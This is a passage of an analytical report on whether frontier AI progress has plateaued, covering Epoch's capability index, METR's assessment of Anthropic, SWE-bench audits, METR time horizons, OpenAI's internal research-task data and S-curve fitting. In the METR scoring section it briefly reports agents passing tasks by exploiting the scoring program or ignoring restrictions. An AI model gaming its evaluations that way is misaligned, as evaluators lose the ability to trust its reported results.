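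The cause of the 2024 speed-up is less clear than its size. Reasoning training probably explains most of the speed-up, but not all of it. Epoch AI also describes the frontier as rising in a straight line since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But the fitted break in the trend came five months before the first reasoning model. In the table of abilities that Ho and colleagues give, Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) scores 1.67, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) 1.81 and its October update 1.97. None of these was a reasoning model, and they improved at about 0.46 units a year, which is faster than the earlier trend.

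If the gains from reasoning training ran out and everything else kept improving at 6 points a year, the index might slow to about 43% of its recent pace. By the working definition, that would be a plateau if k is a half, but not if k is a quarter. This estimate is rough, because developers now put most of their effort into reasoning models, and other models might improve faster if they got more attention.

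### What a straight line on the index means

The index has no natural zero because adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the equation's predicted scores unchanged. It has no natural unit either, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This choice doesn't affect comparisons of pace, since a pace of 0.689 is 1.95 times a pace of 0.352 whatever the unit.

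The choice of curve is a bigger problem, because it determines which steps on the index count as equal. With the logistic curve, a rise of 0.55 units, the paper's yearly average, always multiplies the odds of success by 1.7 on WinoGrande and by 16 on a benchmark with a slope of 5. A straight line on the index means that the odds on a given benchmark grow by the same factor each year, not that models become useful for an equal number of new jobs each year or that each step takes the same amount of research.

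We could also relabel every ability C as e^C and change the curve to match. The predicted scores would stay the same, but the straight line would become exponential growth. If we relabelled C as log C instead, the same record would show growth that slows every year. We can't tell from the benchmark results which label is right. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that IQ has the same problem, since the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

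Converting the index into hours of human work gives it a familiar unit, but equal proportional increases in hours are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results from 26 models on 228 tasks and found that, for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes, length hardly affects how difficult a task is for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

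Even without a unit, the index is good evidence against the claim that the best models have stopped improving, because the record score would still rise on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. But whether they are improving more slowly or faster depends on which differences in score we treat as equal.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* raises a different problem: the set of informative tests keeps changing. The G refers to the general factor that psychologists use to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Suppose a benchmark had a slope of 5 and a difficulty halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-4 would score about 1% on it and Astra about 99%, so we could learn little from even this test about how far apart the two models are. The index therefore has to connect them through a chain of intermediate models and tests. If the early tests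 mostly measured general knowledge and the later ones mostly measure mathematics and programming, the scores at the two ends of the chain reflect different mixtures of skills.

The newest part of the chain is the least reliable. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because most models still score near zero on them. The method could then overestimate the ability of the first model to do well on such a benchmark, which would make the most recent progress look faster than it was until more models had taken the test.

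### One record, several companies

The record line follows whichever company has the highest score at each date, so its shape can differ from every individual company's line. In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observed that the frontier trend hides two separate breaks, one at OpenAI in 2024 and one at Anthropic in late 2025.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Company A's best score is 150 and rises 15 points a year. Company B's best score is 145 and has been rising 10 points a year, until B doubles its pace to 20. B takes a year to catch up, and during that year the record still rises 15 points. After that, B sets the record, which then rises 20 points a year. B's doubling therefore shows up in the record a year late and as an increase of only a third.

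A plateau can disappear from the record in the same way. If A had stopped improving while B kept gaining 10 points a year, as before, the record would have stayed flat for only six months, until B overtook A, and then grown somewhat more slowly than it used to. Anyone who watched only A would have seen progress stop.

A disappointing model from OpenAI is evidence about OpenAI, and supports a claim about AI as a whole only if the other leading companies slowed down too. An acceleration at Anthropic is likewise weak evidence that the whole industry has sped up. If all the companies had benefited from the same advance at the same time, we would expect their breaks to fall close together. Breaks more than a year apart suggest either different causes or one method that some companies adopted later than others. In the second case, part of Anthropic's acceleration would have come from catching up,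 and that part would end once it had caught up.

Splitting the data by company leaves few points in each trend, because each company releases only a few leading models a year. A single unusually good or bad model can therefore move the estimated date of a break by months, and false alarms may well be more common in one company's trend than in the combined record.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

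METR's assessment, published on 5 November 2026, examines a single company, Anthropic, in more depth than any public index can. According to TheZvi and Bot Mutiny, the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models and to data on training compute, efficiency, headcount and the use of AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

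The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR estimates that progress on this index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the newest scores belong to three unreleased systems, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, and that their training finished between July and October. The most recent part of the trend therefore depends on models that outsiders can't test.

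The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis of the data. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, an even wider range, so the choice of analysis matters at least as much as the noise. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

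Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the gap between this estimate of 1.9 and the 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would be a reason to trust Anthropic's own series more. The example of the two companies suggests a third explanation, since a large acceleration at a company that started behind the leader shows up only partly in the industry-wide trend.

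The ratio of 1.9 depends on the earlier rate, and would fall to about 1.6 if Anthropic had really been improving 20% faster before October 2025 than its scores indicated. According to the translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR adds that the AECI may have overestimated the acceleration because it focuses on tasks that are easy to verify. METR says the AECI may also have underestimated it, because some growth rates had recently increased further and the AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

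The most dramatic numbers METR heard came from informal polls, in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about twelve times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. TheZvi notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased its finding, but it doesn't replace evidence that others can check.

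Most of that evidence is missing. METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, and redactions limited how it could present more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That motive is reasonable, but readers still have to rely on METR's judgment. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions some disagreement within the METR team.

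An earlier episode shows how much can depend on access to private information. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement was consistent with these figures, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of mid-July may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

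The dispute over 1.9 matters less for whether AI has plateaued than for forecasts of runaway progress. Even the lowest estimate, 1.1, means that Anthropic's scores were rising slightly faster than before, whereas in a plateau they would rise far more slowly. METR's tests of public models also provide evidence against a plateau. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on those tests and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

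### Tasks that a computer can check

The ECI and the AECI are strong evidence that the best models were still improving in autumn 2026 at the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Their weakness is that those tasks resemble one another. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to verify. In a workplace, tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, the goal can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Combining 38 benchmarks reduces the errors specific to each one, but it can't remove a bias that nearly all of them share.

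If this bias had stayed the same size, it would not affect the trend much, but there is reason to think it has grown. Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewards are easiest to give when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and those tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration of 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Part of the acceleration may therefore reflect a closer match between training and benchmarks.

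If ability on checkable tasks rose 15 points a year and ability on everything else rose 3, an index made only of checkable tasks would show 15, and would still show 15 if progress on everything else stopped. Anthropic's version may have this problem more than Epoch's. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks the close agreement between Anthropic's index and METR's results would make sense if the index includes a lot of agentic coding.

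The two kinds of ability are probably related, since a model that writes better programs can also do more of the work around them. But the index doesn't measure how much of the improvement carries over from one to the other. Citing usage data at OpenAI and Google, Naam argues that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. METR limits its estimate of a doubling to well-specified tasks and is less certain what the acceleration means for broader ones.

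## What do coding and agent benchmarks add, and do they match real work?

Coding and agent benchmarks measure how long a job AI can finish without help, and by that measure the best models were still improving quickly in November 2026. But the benchmarks overstate how long a job agents can handle in real work, since records from inside AI companies show them reliably finishing only much shorter ones. It is harder to say whether progress is also slower on real work than on the benchmarks, because the answer depends on how reliable the agent has to be.

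### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability p then finishes the job with probability p^100.

| Success per step | Finishes 10 steps | Finishes 100 steps | Finishes 1,000 steps | Steps it finishes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 |
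| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 |

Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% raises the success rate on the 100-step job from 37% to 61%. On a test of 500 one-step questions, the same improvement adds half a point, which is less than the noise. If developers kept halving the error rate, the short test would appear to plateau, with gains of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a point, while the length of job that the agent finishes half the time would grow exponentially, doubling with each halving.

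Long jobs also fail to show progress while models still get many individual steps wrong. A model that improves from 50% to 80% success per step gets far better at short questions, but it still has practically no chance of finishing a 100-step job.

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and fatal, and neither is quite true. Agents can notice and repair mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors does as well as one with a success rate of 99.9% per step, so better self-correction can lengthen the jobs an agent completes even if it makes just as many errors per step. Failures also tend to repeat. When METR ran the same model on the same task several times, all the runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas Nguyen and Fithian calculate that independent runs would have agreed in about 60%. This suggests that many failures come from obstacles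 the model can't get past, which reducing random mistakes would not fix.

### SWE-bench and its audits

Carlos Jimenez and colleagues released SWE-bench, the best-known test of multi-step programming, in October 2023. It consists of 2,294 problems that users had reported in twelve open-source Python projects. The model gets the project's code and the report, and has to change the code. It solves the problem if the tests that failed because of the problem now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. The model doesn't see these tests. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 2% of the problems.

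Some SWE-bench problems were impossible to solve as stated, so in August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 that human developers had checked. GPT-4o solved 33% of them. The record rose to 49% that October, 75% with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 81% with Claude Opus 4.5 that November. It was still 81% in February 2026.

That month OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, a little over a quarter of the set. At least 59% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, for example by requiring a detail missing from the problem description. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. It concluded that Verified no longer measured coding ability, stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a harder set, SWE-Bench Pro. Later in 2026 it audited Pro and withdrew that recommendation.

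The audit figures give a rough ceiling for scores. If the tests for 59% of the 138 audited problems reject correct solutions, about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty. A model that solved all the others would score 84%, only about three points above the record of 81%, so a stall at that record is almost no evidence that progress had stopped. A score well above 84% would not be good evidence of progress either, because the model would have to pass faulty tests by remembering the original fix or guessing what the tests require.

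The errors in Pro partly helped the models. Roughly 30% of its tasks are flawed, so the sound tasks can account for at most about 70 of the best models' 80 points. At least about ten points therefore came from flawed tasks.

Most of the rise from 2% to 75% is probably real, because METR's separate set of tasks also shows a large improvement over the same years. But even a perfect score would show only that models can make a contained repair to an existing program when someone has described the problem. The project's maintainers may still reject code that passes its tests.

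### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, which puts short and long tasks on one scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. A model's horizon is not how long it can work by itself, since models usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

No single test was both easy enough for 2019's language models and hard enough for 2025's, so METR combined three. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the easiest part as 66 single steps from a software developer's day, each taking 1 to 30 seconds, and the hardest as research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR's January 2026 version has 228 tasks.

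METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, typically about four times in all, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timing and uses an expert's estimate. It then runs each model several times on every task, and a program scores the result. Finally, it fits a logistic curve for each model:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and p is the model's chance of completing it. The constant α is higher for better models, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which both sides of the equation equal zero, which is t = 2^(α/β).

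If β is 0.69, each doubling of length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have these chances:

| Human time for the task | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of success | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

With this slope, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Both figures come from the same two-constant curve, so they are not independent measurements. In a note for METR, one of the method's main authors points out that getting better at very long tasks can, oddly, lower a model's 80% horizon, because the fitted curve becomes less steep.

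The same curve would give a 99% horizon of about 36 seconds, but that number is unreliable. Measuring it would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with well under 1% of them faulty, according to the note. If faulty tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, every model's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### From minutes to a working week

These are METR's estimates for some of the leading models. The estimates come from different versions of its tasks and calculations, including a correction in March 2026, so small differences between rows mean little.

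| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 to 5 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, but METR's estimated time horizon more than doubled from the first to the second. The intervals around the two horizon estimates overlap so much that this comparison is weak evidence by itself, though it is what we would expect if models had reached the ceiling on Verified but not on METR's tasks.

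METR then began to run out of long enough tasks too. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks in the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds that the times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. She warns against taking the 12-hour figure literally. METR gave only a lower bound for Mythos Preview because it considered its tasks unreliable for measuring above 16 hours.

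A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 critique of the chart, counted just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the newest models. If those 14 tasks alone determined the horizon and β were 0.69, solving eight of them instead of seven would lengthen a model's horizon by a third, and solving nine instead of seven would lengthen it by 80%. The real fit also uses the other tasks, which reduces the effect. The critique also notes that most of the 14 were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning jobs, which developers deliberately train their models to do.

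METR's scoring of rule-breaking adds further uncertainty. An agent sometimes passes a task by exploiting the scoring program or ignoring a restriction. Suppose a model passes 60% of eight-hour tasks but breaks the rules in a third of those passes. With the slope used above, its horizon is 12 hours if the rule-breaking passes count as successes and a little over 5 hours if they count as failures. METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on this choice, so it is poor evidence for either a slowdown or an acceleration.

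On 20 November METR published results on a new set of tasks, including some that take people far longer and others that are more open-ended. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If this second-hand account is right, the horizon is growing about tenfold a year, the same pace that *METR Time Horizons* calculated from the January edition. That post expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so fast. The November figure shows no such slowdown yet.

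### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

Nguyen and Fithian's October 2026 reanalysis examines what a doubling on METR's chart means. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human (t) makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a curve f(log₂(t)) that can be steep in some places and flat in others, and fitted a single curve to all 26 models. A fuller version of their model also gives each task its own difficulty, so two one-hour tasks need not be equally hard, and allows for similarities between related tasks.

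To compare the methods, they repeatedly set aside a fifth of the task families, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results on the fifth they had set aside. Their versions predicted better than the straight line on all twelve measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimate fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

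"Ten times longer" can describe very different amounts of progress, depending on where the increase starts, because the fitted curve is flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

This does not overturn the trend, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the estimates have grown exponentially. They also estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes, and after rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So METR's straight line seems to track ability well, even where the times on its axis are wrong.

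The finding matters more for the future, because nobody knows how difficulty changes with task length beyond about 30 hours. If it rises steeply, the horizon will appear to level off even while models keep improving at the same rate. If it stays flat, the horizon will shoot up with little gain in ability. Adding longer tasks may not prevent either mistake, so someone has to check how the difficulty of those tasks relates to their length.

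### Tidy tasks and messy ones

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace human workers. Every task has a solution that a program can score, and none requires dealing with other agents. Few tasks make the agent economise on a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. He also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, drawn partly from its own circle.

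METR concedes much of this in its note. Choices about how to combine human times can change a horizon by more than 25%, and engineers at the leading companies would be faster than the people METR timed. Horizons are also similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen. The method fails in some fields because human time hardly predicts which tasks a model can do. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success.

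Most of these faults affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. If messy work divides every model's horizon by 30, the doubling time stays the same, and models reach any given task length about five doublings later, or a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. Witkin's objections are therefore strong against reading the chart as a timetable for replacing workers, but weaker against using it to show that models are still improving.

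Errors that grow with task length do affect the trend. A colleague of the note's author pointed out that most of the long tasks have no measured human time. Suppose experts guess twice the true time for every long task but are right about the short ones. A rise from one hour to four would then look like a rise from one to eight. If it took a year, the doubling time would appear to be four months instead of six.

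METR's November tasks begin to test messier work. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show that models lack some of the judgment research requires. They don't show that this judgment has plateaued, because there are no earlier scores to compare them with. A score of zero also can't distinguish a model that is close to producing a useful design from one that is far from it.

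### Research tasks at OpenAI and Google

The most direct challenge to the benchmarks comes from the writer Ramez Naam, who argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026) that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks and forecasts imply. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of nearly any other technology, not a plateau, but thinks that AI's contribution to improving AI would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

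Much of his evidence came from OpenAI, which had started to publish how often its agents succeed at tasks its own researchers give them. The first report, *Research acceleration* (2026), appeared on 6 September. It announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That description gives no success rate, so it would also fit an agent that usually fails at such tasks.

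In November, Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared newer data from OpenAI with a similar chart from Google. He estimated the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates are roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long. He also argued that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

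Part of the gap in level probably comes from whose time is measured. METR uses the time of a skilled programmer who is new to the problem, and someone who knows the code well can be up to ten times as fast, as Naam acknowledges. If that explained a factor of ten, the remaining gap would be three- or fourfold. But a constant difference in speed between the people timed can't explain why one horizon grows more slowly than the other.

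OpenAI's update of 18 November, *Research acceleration* (2026), makes it possible to check the growth. The top two rows below are its figures. The bottom two come from a rough calculation that takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle lengths of the two groups of tasks and draws a logistic curve like METR's through both points.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
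| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% row is only a rough guide because it relies on extending the curve far below two hours. It is consistent with Naam's view that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete reliably has grown slowly. In the 50% row, however, the same agents' horizon doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but far from a plateau.

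The two rows differ because the success rate now falls less steeply as tasks get longer. In March, doubling a task's length halved the odds of success, and in October it cut them by only 37%. One explanation is that many of the remaining failures have little to do with length. Suppose one in ten of the tasks researchers assign is impossible because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent must then complete 89% of the possible ones. If doubling the length halves the odds of success, as in March, this halves the agent's 80% horizon but shortens its 50% horizon by only a fifth. An 80% horizon on real work therefore depends partly on how well a company prepares its tasks.

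Naam's number still matters just as much to an employer who wants to hand over work without checking it, because that requires high reliability, whatever causes the failures. METR's note says that some tasks are worth automating only above 98%. But a slowly growing 80% horizon is weaker evidence that the models themselves are improving slowly.

The agents may also have faced different kinds of task in October than in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers assigned these two kinds of work equally often, the overall rate would be 52%. If four in five assignments were monitoring, it would be 68%, with no change in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's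 warning that such shifts may explain part of the improvement. They could also hide improvement if researchers give better agents harder work.

Naam's conclusion that benchmarks overstate how much work AI can do reliably without supervision holds up well against these figures. His claim of slower growth has narrower support, from a few months at one company, since Google's chart covers a single period and so cannot show growth. Growth in OpenAI's benchmark scores did not slow over the past year. Its internal version of the ECI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 for the whole frontier since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). By Naam's rule of thumb of five points per doubling, that rate would mean almost two doublings of the 80% horizon between March and October, but the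 calculation from real tasks gives less than half of one.

Anthropic has published no comparable series. Naam calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Cotra, who is far more worried about runaway progress than Naam, also wants much more and better concrete evidence.

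### What people get done

Success rates don't measure whether people get more done. METR has tested this by randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, some of the same developers took an estimated 18% less time with newer tools, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. METR considers the newer result unreliable because many developers had become unwilling to do certain tasks without AI and didn't submit them. Leaving out those tasks probably hides some of the benefit. Little other evidence compares similar users with older and newer tools. The change between the two experiments suggests improvement, although the interval for the newer result includes no effect.

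In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Writing code was only one of the constraints on releasing a product, and a better coding agent doesn't remove the others. A company could therefore miss a large improvement in the models if it tracked downloads, and would exaggerate the value of that improvement if it tracked lines of code.

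Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer. But these researchers are unusually skilled users with very large budgets. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct, and that more research activity does not by itself show that science is advancing faster.

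### Which claims of a plateau this evidence can test

METR's time horizon is good evidence against the claim that the best models have stopped improving, at least at software tasks that a program can score. Its error bars are wide, but small compared with its growth from minutes to many hours. The stall on SWE-bench Verified can't support that claim, because it happened just below the benchmark's ceiling.

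The claim that progress has slowed is harder to test because it requires a scale with equal steps. The METR series does not support a slowdown through November 2026, but its newest values depend on new tasks whose difficulty may not increase with length as it did for earlier tasks. OpenAI's internal data show slow growth at 80% reliability and fast growth at 50%, so anyone who claims that real-world progress has slowed has to specify the success rate.

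None of these tests can show whether larger pre-training runs bring smaller gains, because a better score may come from pre-training, reinforcement learning or a better harness.

Whether AI has fallen short of expectations depends on which forecast is used. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was 40. If GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is right, models reached the upper end of that range by November. But they fell well short of the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In that scenario, agents could by about this time complete tasks that take people months.

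Only evidence from real work can test the claim that new models make little difference to most users, and most of that evidence comes from programmers and AI researchers. It contradicts the claim for some of them. Whether time horizons grow or stay flat doesn't settle the question for people in other jobs, because their work may depend on judgment and context that the benchmarks leave out.

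## Can the data tell continued growth from the start of a plateau?

The data can't distinguish a plateau from continued growth until at least several months after the plateau starts, and for METR's time horizon it takes closer to a year. A trend that is about to level off looks almost the same as one that will continue, and the estimates are too uncertain to show the difference when it first appears. As a result, researchers have fitted curves to the same METR results and forecast both a plateau and ever faster growth.

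### Why the curves look alike

An exponential grows by the same percentage in every period. An S-shaped curve starts out the same way but slows as it nears a ceiling. The most common one is the logistic curve, used here to describe growth over time:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the curve reaches half of L and stops getting steeper. At any moment, the curve's percentage growth rate is k · (1 − y/L). This is almost exactly k while y is a small share of L, so the curve is nearly exponential at first. The table compares an S-curve with the exponential it resembles at the start, with time measured in units of their shared early doubling time.

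| Time | Share of ceiling reached | Exponential ÷ S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 doublings before the inflection | 3% | 1.03 |
| 3 doublings before | 11% | 1.13 |
| 1 doubling before | 33% | 1.5 |
| At the inflection | 50% | 2 |
| 2 doublings after | 80% | 5 |

If the horizon doubles every four months, the two curves differ by only 13% one year before the inflection. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 117 to 480 minutes for GPT-5, roughly a factor of two on either side of its estimate. The gap between the curves therefore doesn't reach the size of the error on a single measurement until about the inflection.

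More data from the early years would not help much. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that early data reveal how fast a process grows but very little about what will slow it. They construct a family of curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, and then bend. Even endless perfect measurements from before the bend could not reveal where the ceiling is. Perfect early data would determine the ceiling if we assumed that the curve was logistic, but the answer would then depend on that assumption, and real data are noisy.

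Sandberg and colleagues find that S-curves fitted to early data tend to put the inflection close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. They think this explains a long series of failed predictions that world oil production was about to peak. In a test with a true ceiling of 1 and five noisy points from before the inflection, their average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88. This overstates the method's accuracy, because they had limited the program in advance to ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

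*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in Spain's coronavirus epidemic. Its model fitted the cases up to 29 March 2020 well, but the fit was compatible with both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. The model gave only a 26% probability that the lockdown then in force would make cases peak. Cases peaked around 18 April, after the government had tightened the lockdown. Even with error-free simulated data, the model left a 3% chance of the wrong outcome.

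The same paper shows that a visible bend does not prove that a ceiling is near, because growth may be shifting to a slower exponential. If the doubling time of AI's horizon went from four months to seven, the curve would bend as it would at the start of a plateau. Epidemiologists at least know what ends an epidemic, but there is no agreement on what would end AI's growth.

### The S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted

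In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to METR's 50% horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve in its original study, but had placed the inflection point far in the future.

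A logistic curve gains the most minutes per month at its inflection, and its slope falls to a quarter of that peak only when it reaches 93% of the ceiling. An inflection in the past would therefore not mean that progress had already plateaued. The paper accordingly concludes that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear".

The paper's more elaborate model splits the horizon h into two parts:

h = γ₁ · b(t) · (1 + γ₂ · r(t))

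Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the extra ability from reasoning, which is included only for models with reasoning switched on. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. When both b and r are logistic curves, the best fit has inflection points on 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, the latter four months after the paper appeared.

Because the parts multiply, their percentage growth rates roughly add up, and a new technology can keep the total growing while an older one levels off. The paper proves that, in a simplified version, the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections keeps growing until the last inflection and then flattens. In this version, each part's percentage growth rate always falls, so the total's does too, but METR's horizons grew faster after 2023 than before. The fitted version avoids this conflict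 because it adds reasoning as a new source of growth in late 2024. The paper says that one can judge only from knowledge of the field whether another breakthrough of that size will follow.

These are the average squared errors that the paper reports. The last column gives their square roots, which are easier to interpret.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 |
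| Two-part model with S-curves | 204 | 14 |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 |
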